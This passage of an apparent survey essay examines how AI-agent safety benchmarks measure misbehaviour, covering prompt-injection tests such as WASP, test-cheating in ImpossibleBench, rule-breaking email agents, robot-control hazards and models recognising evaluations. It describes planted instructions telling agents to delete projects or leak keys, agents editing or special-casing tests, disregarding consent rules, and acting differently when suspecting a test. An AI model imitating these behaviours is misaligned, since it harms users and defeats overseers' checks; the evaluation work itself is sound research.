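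| | ToolEmu | OpenAgentSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | GPT-4 makes up the replies | Real shell, files, code and browser in containers |
| Tasks | 144 cases | 356 tasks, some with manipulative colleagues |
| Scoring | A language model | A language model, plus programs that check the final state |
| Whose rate | The safest agent tested | The range across seven models |
| What the rate covers | Tool-related failures | Harmless-looking requests, in runs that reached the point of danger |

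The comparison therefore sets the best result on one benchmark, 23.9%, against the full range of results on the other. The denominators also differ, because OpenAgentSafety's unsafe rates leave out the 35–49% of runs in which agents failed early, often because they couldn't log in or navigate a website. Across all kinds of request, the language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the remaining runs. As a share of all runs, those rates are between 30% and 41%, much closer to ToolEmu's figure.

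The scoring method alone can change the result by as much as the whole gap between the two benchmarks. For o3-mini, the judge found unsafe behaviour in 73% of the relevant runs, while the programs that inspected the final state found it in 32%. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the judge also counts failed attempts. But when Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two people label a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, the people called 71.7% of them unsafe, while the judge called 35.9% of the same runs unsafe. The judge tended to miss unsafe actions that agents took without first saying they would. ToolEmu's evaluator errs in the opposite direction, since people confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it flagged.

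Two benchmarks in the survey are also counterexamples. Agent Security Bench, which is sandboxed, recorded average attack success as high as 84.3%. In WASP, which the survey rates as the most realistic, attackers achieved their goals at most 17% of the time. These two benchmarks aren't properly comparable either, but their results are enough to contradict the survey's claim that the pattern is consistent.

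The ToolEmu contrast shows that a rate measured on one benchmark should not be assumed to hold on the other. It is also compatible with an effect of realism, which is plausible because real tools give an agent more ways to do damage and more distractions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found the highest unsafe rates, 59–75%, in tasks that used a browser, and suggest that cluttered pages distract the agent from the danger. However, their browser tasks also differed from their other tasks in content. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the same models on the same tasks, with the same scoring, once with emulated tools and once with real ones.

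### Security by incompetence

A realistic environment can also lower the recorded rate, because it is harder to use. Evtimov and colleagues showed this with WASP. They planted instructions in a GitLab issue or a Reddit post, where anyone could post them. The user asks the agent for something trivial, such as upvoting a post, and the planted text claims that the agent must first do something else, such as delete the user's project or create an access key and send it to the attacker. WASP paired each of 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two styles of planted text, for 84 tests per agent.

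Evtimov and colleagues used a language model to judge, from the agent's reasoning and actions, whether it had been diverted from the user's request, and a program to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Depending on the model and harness, agents started on the attacker's task in 16–86% of tests and finished it in 0–17%. The researchers called this failure to finish "security by incompetence". When they traced GPT-4o's runs by hand, they found hijacked agents clicking on irrelevant parts of the page or returning to the user's request.

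Incompetence adds another factor to the product of rates, the share of attempts that the agent completes:

harm rate = opportunity rate × attempt rate × completion rate

OpenAI's o1 started the attacker's task in 85.7% of tests and finished it in 16.7%, or about a fifth of the tasks it started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished about 7% of those it started. Suppose an agent always has the opportunity to do harm, attempts it in half of its runs and completes 5% of those attempts. It does harm in 2.5% of runs. If its successor is equally willing but completes 80% of attempts, the rate rises to 40%. A company that had treated the 2.5% as a measure of good character would greatly underestimate how often the successor does harm.

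Better interfaces can have the same effect as better models. Evtimov and colleagues found that agents did much better on ordinary tasks when the harness handled the log-in and offered ready-made browsing actions than when they worked from screenshots with a mouse. The models also differed between harnesses, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But an interface that helps an agent finish its work will also help a hijacked or misaligned agent finish, unless the interface restricts what the agent can reach.

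Later results have only partly followed this logic. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after they started following the planted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports WASP attack success rates for later tool-calling agents of 36–61% on the Reddit tasks and 15–29% on the GitLab tasks, although these rates may not use the same definition of success as the original 0–17%.

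Other recent results point the opposite way. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that the high success rates of published attacks, between 42% and 98%, come mostly from retired models, and that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in 4.8% against Kimi K2, which scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of scientific knowledge, so ability alone doesn't determine how easily an agent is hijacked. The most likely explanation is that developers have trained newer models to ignore planted instructions, so these models try to follow them less often even though they are better able to carry them out.

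That training may be narrower than the scores suggest. *ceLLMate* (2025) notes that WASP's fixed attacks no longer challenge newer models much. When *On Task, Off Track* changed the attacker's goal to a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0–2% to 3–16% on the first try, and to 7–32% within three tries. Models may also behave well in some runs because they suspect a test. When asked in *WARP*, they classed over half of the runs on WASP, AgentDojo and InjecAgent as tests. All of this evidence concerns hijacking, and a model that has learned to ignore strangers' instructions may not have learned to leave alone a stray password that would help it finish its own task.

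Evaluators can separate safety from incompetence by counting misbehaviour only among agents that can do the work. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks made through the reusable instruction packages called skills, also reports results for only the runs in which the agent fully completed its legitimate task. Attacks succeeded in 24% of these runs for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness and 54% for GLM-5.1 in Codex, so incompetence can't explain why those agents fell for some attacks or resisted others. Li and colleagues similarly recommend comparing models that are equally useful. Only 15 of the 40 benchmarks they examined report both safety and useful work, and three of those 15 combine them into a single score.

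### Faults in the tests themselves

All of these comparisons depend on each benchmark scoring its own tasks correctly, which benchmarks often fail to do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for auditing benchmarks. Two of its three parts concern validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the score correctly shows whether the agent solved the task. The third part covers what a benchmark's developers report about it.

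The checklist's best-known finding is about tau-bench, where an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop while a second language model plays the customer. A program grades each run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and in some tasks by looking for certain text in the agent's replies. In one task, the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returns immediately without reading anything also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. This agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent that dumps all its data into the conversation scores 40% and 9.6%.

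This is a failure of outcome validity, and it matters for safety because the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes include some where the right behaviour is to decline to act. The agent gets credit for respecting the airline's policy without ever reading it. Many safety tests have the same weakness. A do-nothing agent never deletes a file or leaks a password, so it would look perfectly safe on most of the 24 benchmarks in the survey that measure only unsafe behaviour. The state-checking programs in OpenAgentSafety also label an agent "safe" whether it refused a dangerous request or got stuck at the log-in page, which is one reason Vijayvargiya and colleagues added a judge.

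WASP has a similar task-validity problem. In one task, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue, saying that the team is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the planted text. An agent may therefore count as resisting the attack without ever seeing it, in which case the opportunity rate is lower than the test's design implies.

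Faults like these rarely show up in the final score, so finding them requires reading the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of what goes into an agent, what it does at each step and what comes out. The paper singles out the agent's written reasoning because signs of intent often appear there before the agent acts. This makes logs especially useful for telling misaligned behaviour from a mistake.

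The largest demonstration is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks of web browsing, coding, science and customer service, and kept 2.5 billion tokens of logs. Using language models to help read the logs, the team found agents that searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, which can inflate scores. They also found agents that misused customers' credit cards while booking flights, a safety failure in a benchmark meant to measure ability. The logs also exposed a major bug in one of the harnesses for tau-bench, so any comparison of models by those scores would partly have reflected the bug. The team discovered it only after paying for an expensive set of runs.

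### Which benchmarks have been repaired

Developers have since fixed some of these benchmarks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes tau-Bench Verified, a corrected version of tau-bench that deals with dozens of invalid tasks. According to its catalogue entry, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the US AI Safety Institute's version of AgentDojo, removes low-quality tasks, adds new attacks that try to steal data in bulk, and includes bug fixes, most of which the original project has adopted.

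*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a strengthened variant of WASP. The agent must now read the issue and post one comment if it mentions critical data loss and a different one if it doesn't, so it can no longer finish the task without encountering the planted text. The variant also drops the original issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", which hinted at the attack. This is one research team's modification, and results on the original WASP should still be interpreted with the flaw in mind.

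Newer benchmarks now report against the checklist from the start. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, gives an agent that does nothing a score of zero, because the tasks require it to deliver files. Its developers also keep some tasks private to detect models that have learned the public ones. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) denies the agent access to the grading data, has a second agent compute the score, and has a third check the logs for cheating. Both benchmarks test ability, and their developers assessed their own work.

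These repairs make scores more accurate records of what happened in the test, but they can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. If an agent scores lower on tau-Bench Verified than its predecessor did on the original, it may be worse, or the original may have given its predecessor credit for doing nothing.

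## Experiments that change an agent's tools and working conditions

Hopman and colleagues (2026) reportedly cut an agent's rate of scheming, or covertly working against what its developers want, from 59% to 3% by removing a single tool. They also reportedly found that closer oversight sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25%. The drop doesn't show that the agent became less inclined to scheme, because it may have needed the tool to do so. If it did, it had fewer opportunities to scheme but may have been just as likely to take them, and removing the tool prevents harm only where deployed agents lack it too.

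A high starting rate can also come from the prompt. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks with built-in chances to scheme, set in Google's own alignment research codebases. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt urged them to be goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. So it helps to check which instructions produced a rate before asking how a missing tool affected it.

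### Whether anyone wrote the rules down

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested the effect of instructions in a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff. The agent's job was to email quarterly performance updates to clients. It could search 415 invented contact records, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails. The simulation logged the emails but never delivered them. Only 14 contacts were eligible for an update.

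One version of the agent's instructions stated that only existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing were eligible for the email. The other version stated only that the agent helped the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. In both versions, a simulated manager complained six times that too few people were getting the email but never gave permission to break a rule. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day".

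The model, deepseek-chat, did 15 runs with each set of instructions. It emailed ineligible people in 4 runs when the rules were in its instructions and in 13 when they were not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 2 runs instead of 4 because it uses the figure from a milder version with three complaints. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. Only 14 of them were eligible, and 131 had no demonstrable consent on file, which can make the email a criminal offence in Hong Kong.

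Not all of this is misaligned behaviour. An agent that has never seen the firm's rules may break them out of ignorance, and the 13 runs don't show whether the agent was unaware of the rules or disregarded them. The 4 runs with written rules are better evidence of misalignment, because the agent had been given the rules and still emailed ineligible people.

The experiment hardly tested the claim in the paper's subtitle that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines compliance. Apart from deepseek-chat, Voroshilov ran only GPT-4o, in two runs that both used the vague instructions and hit a step limit before they finished. The results show that writing the rules down matters a great deal for one model on one task, but they can't show that it matters more than the choice of model. Voroshilov was also the only person who scored the breaches, and has a commercial interest in advising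 firms on AI governance.

The firm's records affected which rule the agent broke. When 14 contacts were eligible, ignoring investor status would have raised the pool to 94, and ignoring consent would have raised it to 140. The agent ignored investor status and respected consent. In another version of the records, only 8 contacts were eligible and ignoring investor status would have raised the pool only to 19. The agent then ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever rule is most convenient to break and gives no weight to the law. But in the first version, ignoring consent would have added more recipients, so the agent may have given consent some weight and ignored it only when ignoring investor status would add few. Under either explanation, an agent could pass a test that used one firm's records and still break a different rule at another firm.

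### Stopping the action without stopping the attempt

Voroshilov then added four controls to the agent that had vague instructions. The first put the authorised purpose into every turn of the conversation. The second made the contact search refuse queries that were too broad. The third kept a log, and the fourth checked each email against the rules before the agent sent it.

| Controls in place | Runs with over-broad searches | Runs that emailed ineligible people | Emails the check blocked |
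|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | no check |
| Rules stated once in the instructions | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | no check |
| Purpose in every turn, log, check | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Log and check only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

The agent with only a log and a check did no harm, but it tried to email ineligible people several times in every run. The check prevents the harm as long as the firm keeps it in place. If the firm looks only at its sent emails, though, it will see perfect compliance and won't know how much that depends on the check. Two of these runs also reached no recipients, so the agent avoided harm in them but failed to do its job.

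Voroshilov calls each control sufficient by itself, which is more than the table shows. No run tested the search limit alone, and every run that repeated the purpose also used the check. The check never had to block anything in those runs, which is encouraging, but with 15 runs the difference between 4 breaches and none could still be due to chance.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same pattern with more models in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models forbidden requests in fields such as medicine, finance and law, for example to pull up patient records. They ran each request with no monitoring, with silent logging, and with software that blocked forbidden tool calls. Across 17,420 runs, including some with legitimate requests, blocking reduced leaks of personal information for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. The models learned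 of the block only when a call failed, so this is a weak test of deterrence. The experiment also measures obedience to harmful requests, not misaligned behaviour.

Changing a few sentences in the system prompt had more effect, moving the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording therefore changed how often the models attempted forbidden calls, while blocking only stopped those attempts from succeeding.

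### A sandbox that made its agent look safe

While building the simulation, Voroshilov found four faults in it, none of which produced an error message:

- If the agent phrased a search in a way the tool did not recognise, the tool returned no matches, so the agent concluded that no such clients existed.
- If the agent misspelled the name of a field, the tool ignored that filter and returned the whole database. The agent then believed it was looking at a filtered list.
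- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't notice its own mistakes.
- Searches returned the first fifty records in the order the program had created them, and the eligible clients came first. However broad its search, the agent never saw anyone ineligible.

The second fault could make a careful agent look reckless, while the fourth hid the behaviour the experiment was built to measure. The fourth fault cut the opportunity rate to zero, but the logs still showed a normal search followed by a normal list of clients. No failing test revealed it. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, and threw out 51 pilot runs.

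The analysis also had faults. At first, the scoring program counted blocked emails as sent, which reversed the result for the controls. Few papers describe their failures in this much detail, so it is hard to know how common such faults are. A low rate of misbehaviour is more convincing when the researchers have shown that the forbidden action works in their sandbox, for instance by carrying it out themselves.

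### When tools fail

Tools fail for ordinary reasons, such as an overloaded server, and how an agent responds can affect safety. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that can choose a more powerful tool when one with limited permissions is enough. For example, an agent that needs to read one order might use an administrator's tool that can also delete orders. Across eight subject areas, agents often chose the more powerful tool, and more often still after a temporary failure. Telling agents to prefer the limited tool helped only a little once tools had failed, but training them on this choice helped substantially.

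*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The first call to a standard tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the powerful tool works immediately. The agent could therefore finish the job within its limits by retrying the standard tool. In a curated environment whose tools never fail, the agent would have less reason to switch to the powerful tool, so a tester would record fewer switches than the same agent makes in deployment and could miss the tendency. Choosing a more powerful tool than the job needs isn't always misaligned behaviour, though, since the developer offered the tool and may not have forbidden it.

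Error messages can also make agents give up. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, studied the text that servers return when a call fails. In their tasks, the agent's login had expired and a login tool was available. The error message either gave only the cause or also included an instruction to type a terminal command, which the agents couldn't do. Five OpenAI models, each run three times on 24 scenarios, completed 82% of the tasks when the message gave only the cause and 45% when it included the instruction. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, fell from 75% to 6%. It usually left the user to fix the login, although it could have done so with its own tools.

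None of this is misconduct, but an agent that stops at the first expired login does very little harm afterwards, which is another case of security by incompetence. If the error message named the login tool, the agent could log back in and continue, and the recorded rate of misbehaviour could rise with no change in the model.

### When the world doesn't wait

Most agent tests pause the environment while the model thinks. This is realistic for a coding agent working on a file, but a robot's controller has to choose an action while a nearby cyclist keeps moving.

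*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that pause. Eight models that read images and text steered a simulated robot along city pavements, past pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. Each model drove the same 36 routes twice in the most crowded conditions, once with the simulation stopped while the model chose its next move and once with it still running.

| | World pauses | World keeps moving |
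|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Collisions per episode while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.31 |

The zero in the last row follows from the design, because nothing can hit the robot while the world stands still. The 34.31 mostly measures how long the robot stood among moving people. Across the eight models, the product of average response time and average number of decisions accounted for 93.4% of the variation in collisions. When the researchers set the models to think harder, collisions during action fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

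These collisions come from slow reactions rather than misaligned choices, and a faster computer would avoid many of them. Collisions during action nearly doubled, more likely because the robot moved based on out-of-date images than because the model was careless. However, running in real time may not account for the whole difference, because the two modes also used different prompts. The real-time prompt encouraged shorter moves, which mean more decisions and more time spent standing still while the model thinks.

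The paused test is still misleading for anyone choosing a model. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions when the world paused, and Claude Fable had the fewest when it kept running. Grok had relatively few collisions in the paused world but the most in the running one. The paused test failed to reveal a danger of deployment, although that danger was not a bad tendency in the model.

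### From advising a robot to controlling one

The hazards in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) mostly stay in place, so slow reaction explains much less. Each of the eleven tasks pairs a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger somewhere in the scene. In one, a colleague asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents. In the main version of each task, the only safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times without giving new information about the danger.

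Alt gave six models the same eleven tasks in six settings. The settings ranged from answering a chat question about what an imagined robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm by issuing one command at a time and seeing the result. Each model attempted each task ten times per setting. The share of runs with the dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm, and it rose on every task.

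The average combines very different results for open-weight and closed models. For the three open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to run, the rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Both GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, while Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% without a trend. A chat test would therefore not reveal the danger of using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to control a robot, since in chat it was about as safe as the GPT models.

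The models pointed out the danger before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs. Before pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the mixture would release chlorine gas and wrote, "I'll pour and then mention in the final report". The figure was only 55% in the two settings where the model acted step by step, and in 32% of the unsafe runs there, it never mentioned the danger. The program that looked for such remarks also had less text to search in those runs. Failure to recognize the danger could therefore still explain a good part of the increase.

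It is unclear how much of this counts as misaligned behaviour. In 41% of the unsafe runs, the model first declined and then gave in when the operator insisted, which is closer to obedience than to misalignment. Nearly all of Claude Fable 5.2's failures with step-by-step control were of this kind. It acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 runs and gave in later in 54 more. The bleach example is closer to misalignment, because a person who asks for a buffer solution doesn't want chlorine gas, and the model had predicted this result before it poured.

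Alt's design has limits beyond the small number of tasks. Alt used the simulator's records to determine whether a controlled arm had done something dangerous, but a language model judged the written answers. Alt checked 50 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 48, but only three answers in that sample had been judged unsafe, so the check shows little about how reliable the "unsafe" verdicts are. The experiment also doesn't show which step from chat to control matters most. Only the change from a written description to an image had a statistically clear effect by itself.

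A model's choices early in a task can keep it from reaching the decision the task is meant to test. One task was designed so that a robot would knock over a bacterial culture during an earlier job and the model would then decide what to do about the spill. When the two GPT models controlled a robot step by step, they both declined the earlier job, so there was no spill. Alt left these 40 runs out of the analysis. Counting them as safe would have credited the models with handling a spill that never happened.

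### Giving the agent an approved way to stop

An agent given an impossible task can fail, cheat or report the problem, but many test environments give it no way to report. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks in which the written description of the program contradicts the automatic tests that check it. For example, the description might imply that a function should return 2, while the test passes only if it returns 3. Agents had instructions to follow the description and not to change the tests, so they could pass only by breaking the instructions, and the pass rate therefore measures how often they cheated.

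Researchers tested models on 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench with directly contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. The researchers then told the models that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a set phrase that flagged the error for a person and ended the run. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This option reduced performance on ordinary tasks relatively little.

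The original instructions had already told the agents to stop and point out faulty tests. But the harness kept returning the failed tests and prompting them to try again, so they had no effective way to stop. Allowing repeated attempts had raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. For the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on the lack of a way to stop.

The exit seems to actually prevent cheating, since the models chose it when they could still have cheated. But it protects a company only if the company offers the same exit in deployment and has someone reading the flags. Otherwise, the test underestimates how often the agent cheats when it is stuck. These are also 2025 models, and given the large difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, an exit may not work equally well for their successors.

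Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer see the requirements they had to meet. Making the tests read-only blocked the simplest way to cheat, which was to edit them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly that way. GPT-5 and o3 used several methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result, which read-only files don't prevent. Displacement is most likely here, because an agent that can't edit the tests can still cheat in its own code. Zhong and colleagues counted every method in the total cheating rate, so a switch from one method to another would not look like less cheating. A monitor that checked only for edited test files would have missed the switch.

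A safe way to finish the job can also reduce harm. In a second version of ten *SayDo* tasks, the scene included a harmless way to carry out the operator's request, such as a jar of disinfectant beside the sink. The rate of dangerous actions fell from 18% to 8% when models gave a single answer and from 40% to 25% when they worked step by step. Some of the dangerous actions therefore came from a drive to finish the task, as Alt suggests. But models took the safe route in only 29% of the step-by-step runs, compared with 55% of the single answers. The GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of the step-by-step runs even with a safe route available. Those responses were safe but not very useful to a laboratory.

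Models also differ in how readily they turn to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds that the confidence level at which models hand over a decision differs by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and that model size doesn't predict this level. Giving models more time to think and telling them what errors and human reviews cost brought their choices close to the best possible. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, which are much simpler than deciding whether to report a contradiction in the middle of a coding job. Still, if agents are given a way to hand decisions to a person, one model may use it sensibly while another ignores it and a third overuses it.

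Oversight can also give agents a way to raise problems with their tasks. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents shared a chat channel that had a rule about what they could post. Telling them that a human auditor reviewed the chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of these posts pointed out a contradictory test, and several addressed "the team lead". The agents seem to have treated the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating on the tasks fell slightly, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

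A test that counted only posts that broke the channel's rule would make it look as if oversight had made these agents worse. When an experiment finds more misbehaviour under closer oversight, as Hopman and colleagues' reportedly did, the increase could be concealment or defiance, but it could also be agents trying to report a problem in the wrong place. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a test of another possibility, that agents warned about monitoring move their cheating to a channel they believe nobody watches.

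### The same task through an API and through a browser

The shop from the opening example could give its agent a browser or an application programming interface (API), which lets software call the shop's functions directly. Researchers have compared the two mainly on how well agents do the work, and the performance gap appears to be closing.

| Comparison | Screen or web pages | Programmed interface |
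|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 59.1% | 48.2%, or 69.3% with added commands |
| Robot navigation with a guide | 63.4% | 67.4% |
| Finding objects in 3D scans | 28.1 | 26.7 |

The first row comes from *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 440 desktop tasks with the same starting states and the same checks on the result. The best agent using the screen beat the best agent using commands until the researchers added missing commands. The other two rows come from *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which held the model and the available operations constant. The two routes scored within four points of each other on all four tasks. Results from a year earlier favoured programmed interfaces more clearly. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), shopping agents using programmed interfaces scored an average of 9 points higher than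 agents reading web pages, on a measure that combines how many of the right products an agent finds and how many of its answers are right.

Agents can behave differently even when their scores are similar. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave agents the same actions in two forms, as MCP tools and as typed commands. In 94.3% of 2,004 pairs of runs, the agent's choices or their results diverged at some point. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but the effect on scores could be large. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 on simulated household tasks with commands and 20.1 with MCP tools, though it did slightly better with MCP on a shopping task. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will behave the same way through two interfaces that offer the same actions.

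There is less evidence on safety, and it mostly concerns the browser's disadvantages. *RealGUINoise* (2026) adds interference of the kind found on real screens and reports lower safety scores for every agent, by 3.2% to 20.3% for desktop and web agents. One phone agent fell from a perfect safety score on clean screens to 54.3%. Agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) often completed their tasks while accepting abusive data-collection terms or manipulative default settings on the page. A typed tool would remove much of this material from what the agent sees.

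Extra tools can help an agent notice a problem. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), phone agents with added tools did better on several safety-critical tasks because they could quickly look through relevant information, such as old text messages related to a possible crime. An agent limited to the screen would have to scroll through those messages, and might not do so.

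These results don't show whether moving from a browser to an API prevents, hides or displaces misaligned behaviour, because the researchers measured competence, resistance to manipulation or general safety instead. A model could also appear safer with a browser than with a well-designed API because it uses the browser less competently, a problem that *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes in tests of phone agents. A direct test would give one model the same permissions and the same forbidden shortcut in both the browser and the API, and count attempts separately from successes.

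## Experiments that make tests look more like real use

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, even when testers have closely matched the tools and permissions of real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It drew public attention in October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it and wrote, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Researchers have since tried to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use, and to find out whether models behave worse in them.

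### How a model recognises a test

A model's instructions, its list of tools, the files it opens, the user's messages and the results of its tool calls can each reveal that it is being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish simulated coding sessions from real ones, then examined its reasoning when it answered correctly. Its reasons included overly clean sessions, unrealistic user behavior, pressure that seemed artificial and inconsistent tool results.

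*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between environments and tasks that make a model suspect it is being tested. Suppose testers want to know whether the shop's support agent would misuse an administrator's password. If their copy of the shop has six customers and a folder containing only a password file, the environment reveals the test. They could fix this by copying the shop's real systems. But if the task also includes a notice that the agent will be shut down tonight and a script that would prevent it, the model may still suspect a test, because support agents rarely encounter either at work.

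Task-driven awareness is harder to remove, but it doesn't always make a test misleading. Souly and colleagues argue that if agents met the same tasks equally often in deployment, they would be just as suspicious there, and the test would still represent deployment. But many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to agents.

Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to rate those with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test might therefore also behave well in some alarming real situations, but relying on this would be unwise.

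### Simulated audits

Much of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In a Petri audit, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario to test another (the target). A researcher gives the auditor a short seed instruction, such as to find out whether a coding agent will tamper with its own shutdown script. The auditor then writes the target's standing instructions, defines its tools and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor returns a plausible made-up result without running any program. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

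Simulating the environment makes it easy to test situations that would be dangerous or expensive to build. But a made-up file system has to stay consistent over dozens of calls, and the auditor may invent tools that are suspiciously convenient for misbehaving. If the target refuses or says it suspects a test, the auditor can usually return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Because the auditor is looking for misbehaviour, the share of audits that find it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

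Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against evaluation awareness, including a filter that scores each of the auditor's actions for realism and sends low-scoring ones back for revision.

### Measuring whether a model can tell

The simplest measure is how often the target mentions that it might be in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Souly and colleagues recorded no such mentions from GPT-5, for example, but they couldn't read its full reasoning. Asking the model afterwards whether a session was a test can give too high a figure. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

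They therefore used the realism win rate. A judge model receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ranks them by realism. The measure is

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic / all pairs

A judge that can't tell audit transcripts from real ones gives a rate of about 50%, and one that always identifies the audit gives 0%. At 10%, the judge is right nine times out of ten. The judge's accuracy is probably closer to an upper bound on a model's awareness of being tested, because a model that can pick out a test when asked may not be thinking about the question while it works. The rate also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. If these are all routine coding sessions, the judge can do well by labeling the higher-stakes transcript as the audit.

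### Using real prompts, tools and code

Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to remove the clues in the environment that reveal a test. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and used them to build an imitation of Claude Code's harness on top of Petri. They then ran tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code in the imitation. Three Claude models tried to distinguish the results from the original sessions. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

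The same harness did not disguise tests of sabotage. In these scenarios, the target was a research assistant inside an AI company, assigned to change or monitor another model, for example by making it less inclined to resist shutdown. All three Claude models could still identify these sessions as tests when asked, often because of the high stakes. Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

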